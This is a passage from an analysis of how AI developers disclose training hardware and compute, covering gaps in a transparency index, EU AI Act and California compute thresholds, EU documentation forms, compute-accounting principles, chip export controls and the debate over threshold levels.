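The index asks about hardware for the final training run, which can be a small part of the computation behind a model. For example, Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth, made while Meta was still training it, is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 23 times the operation count for Maverick. At the speed Meta reported, Behemoth would need about 37 million GPU-hours, five times the total for Scout and Maverick together. Meta reported using about 32,000 GPUs for Behemoth, but the index wasn't scoring that model, and data on Maverick's hardware alone would leave out this much larger cluster.

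Hardware data may also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good answers. Under the index's notes, total FLOP should cover "all model stages", but the hardware question covers only the "primary hardware", so a developer could answer it with the cluster for initial training alone. Meta's GPU-hours cover only pre-training, although Meta says a later stage of reinforcement learning improved Maverick considerably. The usual utilisation figures may not apply to this stage, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers.

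Experiments may be the largest omission. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that big AI companies are putting a lot of their total compute into experiments to find out which training methods work best. The 2025 index has a separate indicator for FLOP including experiments, but no indicator for the chips used to run them.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop GPT-5 overall. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Chip counts and durations for the final runs alone would have suggested that OpenAI was using less compute to develop its models.

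## How laws and regulators use hardware data

Governments can demand figures that developers keep from the public. The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models face stricter rules, so developers of large models have to calculate it even if they never publish it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for using compute this way. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that supplies the chips, could check it without seeing a developer's methods. Because compute is expensive, a threshold directs regulation at the developers with the most money.

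### Thresholds in force

| Threshold | Rule | Effect | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | The Commission generally treats a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, as a general-purpose AI model | About 33 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | About 3,300 |
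| 10^26 operations | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model | About 33,000 |

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a special class for models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve chips in advance anyway. Developers report the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method.

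A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Enforcement of the AI Act rules that already applied started on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), although the EU postponed other parts of the Act that year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released in the EU before August 2025 into compliance.

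California's law, in effect since January 2026, counts the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt more directly with hardware. It required companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### What the EU asks developers to document

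The Commission accepts the same hardware formula that Epoch AI uses, which multiplies the number of chips by duration, peak speed and utilisation. Developers may instead count operations from the model's design. Either way, they should believe that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. This margin is much stricter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its "confident" estimates, but developers can measure their utilisation directly.

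Public hardware data can help regulators estimate a model's compute. In its own examples, the Commission did this for two of eight unnamed models, using the GPU-hours from the model card and assuming 50% utilisation. For one model, 370,000 H100-hours gave an estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The AI Act also requires developers to keep records of the computing resources and time they used for training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, includes a form for these records. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's lead researchers, was vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's transparency chapter. The *Model Documentation Form* gives different readers different levels of detail:

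| Information | AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No field | No field |
| Chip type and chip-days | To one significant figure | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used in training | To two significant figures | To two significant figures |

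Companies that build products on the model do not receive this information, but they do receive a description of the hardware needed to run the model.

The AI Office can estimate the average number of chips in use by dividing chip-days by calendar days. The form's sample figures are 90 days, 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days, which give an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. Because the sample figures are rounded, the average number of A100s could be anywhere from 3,700 to 5,300. The average can also be far below the size of the cluster, as it was for IBM. But chip-days are enough to check a FLOP figure. At 40% utilisation, the sample chip-days come to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

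National authorities could probably work out more than the form's ranges show. If they knew or guessed the type of chip, they could use the energy figure to estimate chip-hours, and then training compute.

The AI Office has to request the documentation, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Developers of open models are exempt if their licences meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption probably covers some of the developers that disclose the most. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. Among open models, IBM reported about 0.8 million for Granite, and DeepSeek used 2.8 million H800-hours for V3.

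### What US law asks for

California's law requires a public report on each new model above the threshold, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require any developer to publish its training compute or the number or type of its chips, so a developer could comply and still score zero on the hardware indicator. Developers may also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, if they explain the removal and keep the full version.

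The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to decide what developers must publish. The bill listed the computing power used to train and run a model among the subjects for the agency to consider, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues write that the first edition of the index influenced the bill.

### Public and confidential disclosure

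Public disclosure lets anyone check a developer's numbers, compare companies and follow trends. Competitors see the same numbers.

A regulator that receives the same numbers in confidence can apply a threshold and question the developer about gaps. It can also compare the hardware calculation with the operation count, one of the checks that Erben and colleagues discuss. They also consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which could reveal training runs that a developer never declared. An outside auditor could do some of this work and publish only its conclusion, such as whether a model passed 10^25 FLOP.

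Confidential reporting largely resolves the concern about trade secrets. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials who receive the documentation must protect trade secrets and keep the data secure. Leaks remain possible, but competitors can learn much less from a confidential file than from a published report. A developer that already records chip-days for the AI Office also can't easily argue that collecting them for the public would be too much work.

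But confidential reporting gives researchers, customers and journalists almost no information. The European Commission only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. The AI Act also provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but people may learn that a model is on the list without learning how much compute or which chips its developer used. Outsiders also can't spot the regulator's mistakes. The index's scorers once accepted a chip speed from IBM as a figure for total training compute, and outsiders can spot that error only because the report is public.

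### What counts as training compute

Two developers with identical chip records can report different totals if they count different work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles to make this harder to exploit:

1. Count everything the developer spends on computing and other technical work for the model, including teacher models and discarded versions.
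2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures aren't practical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Separate thresholds for money and computation matter because a developer can substitute one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write data, which takes no computation, or generate data with a model, which is cheaper but takes a lot of computation. The second principle also has a loophole, since a developer could openly release a half-finished model and then build on it without the earlier work counting toward the thresholds. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example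 in the six months before the new project began.

The Frontier Model Forum's method is narrower. It covers only end-to-end training, leaves out repeated operations and discarded versions, and lets the calculation vary with context. Google endorses this method but withholds its own numbers. Casper and colleagues argue that developers could use the method's exceptions to hide much of their work from regulators.

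Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of the R1 model that served as a teacher. The example is less clear than they suggest, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3. The teacher was therefore presumably an earlier version, and its cost is unknown.

The EU guidelines fall between the two approaches:

| Work | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
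|---|---|---|
| Repeating operations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Count | Count |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Leave out |

If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, or a third more. A developer that uses the hardware formula has to exclude the repeated operations from its utilisation figure to follow the EU guidelines.

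Counting a teacher model's training compute can make an even bigger difference. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its own, but its teacher, Behemoth, is well above it. Maverick would therefore pass the threshold under the first of the seven principles, which counts Behemoth's training, but not under the EU guidelines, which leave it out. The EU approach does avoid counting the same teacher five times when five models learn from it.

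### Suppliers and export controls

Unlike a FLOP total, the type of chip a developer uses shows which company it depends on and whether a government could cut off the supply.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which NVIDIA designed for China after the US restricted exports of its best chips in 2022. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 for AI training but slower links to other chips, so a FLOP total alone can't show which one was used. The chip's name shows that DeepSeek used hardware made to comply with US rules and was exposed to any tightening of them, as happened when the US banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023.

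Reports cited by Ríos and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips. If so, DeepSeek has become less dependent on American suppliers, but its own documents don't show by how much. "A mix" could mean a small experiment on Huawei chips or an equal split between the two suppliers. The number of chips of each type, or the chip-hours for each, would show which it was.

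The chips that run a finished model are weaker evidence, because a company can serve a model on Huawei hardware and still need NVIDIA's to train the next one. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Ríos and colleagues found that Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, was the only notable developer in their audit to name Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents.

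US rules now cover rented chips as well. Chinese developers had been able to use NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Outsiders now need to know the type, owner and location of the chips to judge a developer's exposure to these rules. The index has a separate indicator for the provider, but the provider's name doesn't always reveal where the chips are.

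These rules also give Chinese developers a reason to keep their hardware secret that IBM and Writer don't have. A precise answer could reveal that a developer has chips it wasn't supposed to have, or could draw attention to a supplier that the US might restrict next.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics object that compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability, and therefore to its risk. The European Commission also calls it "an imperfect proxy". Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, say the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering and training them on data generated by other models. Better training methods also produce the same capability with less compute. A threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model trained with little compute and include a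 larger one that is no longer unusual.

Most of the political pressure concerns the second error. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. As of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

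There is a similar debate in the United States, where David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He says that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP and that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones. If training compute grows fivefold per year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, so the proposed threshold would match the frontier of roughly early 2024.

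Supporters reply that compute only has to work as a first filter. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine more closely. The EU partly follows this approach, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This seems a good answer to the complaint that compute is imprecise, because regulators need some way to choose models before anyone can test them. It works less well for models the filter misses, since the Commission would have to learn about their capabilities some other way.

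The reply also depends on regular updates to the threshold. Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, well over the recommended 10 to 20. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological progress makes this necessary. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it hadn't committed to a change. To choose a new threshold that catches only the top 10 or 20 models, the Commission needs to know how much compute each of them used. Developers' notifications should give it much better figures than the public has.
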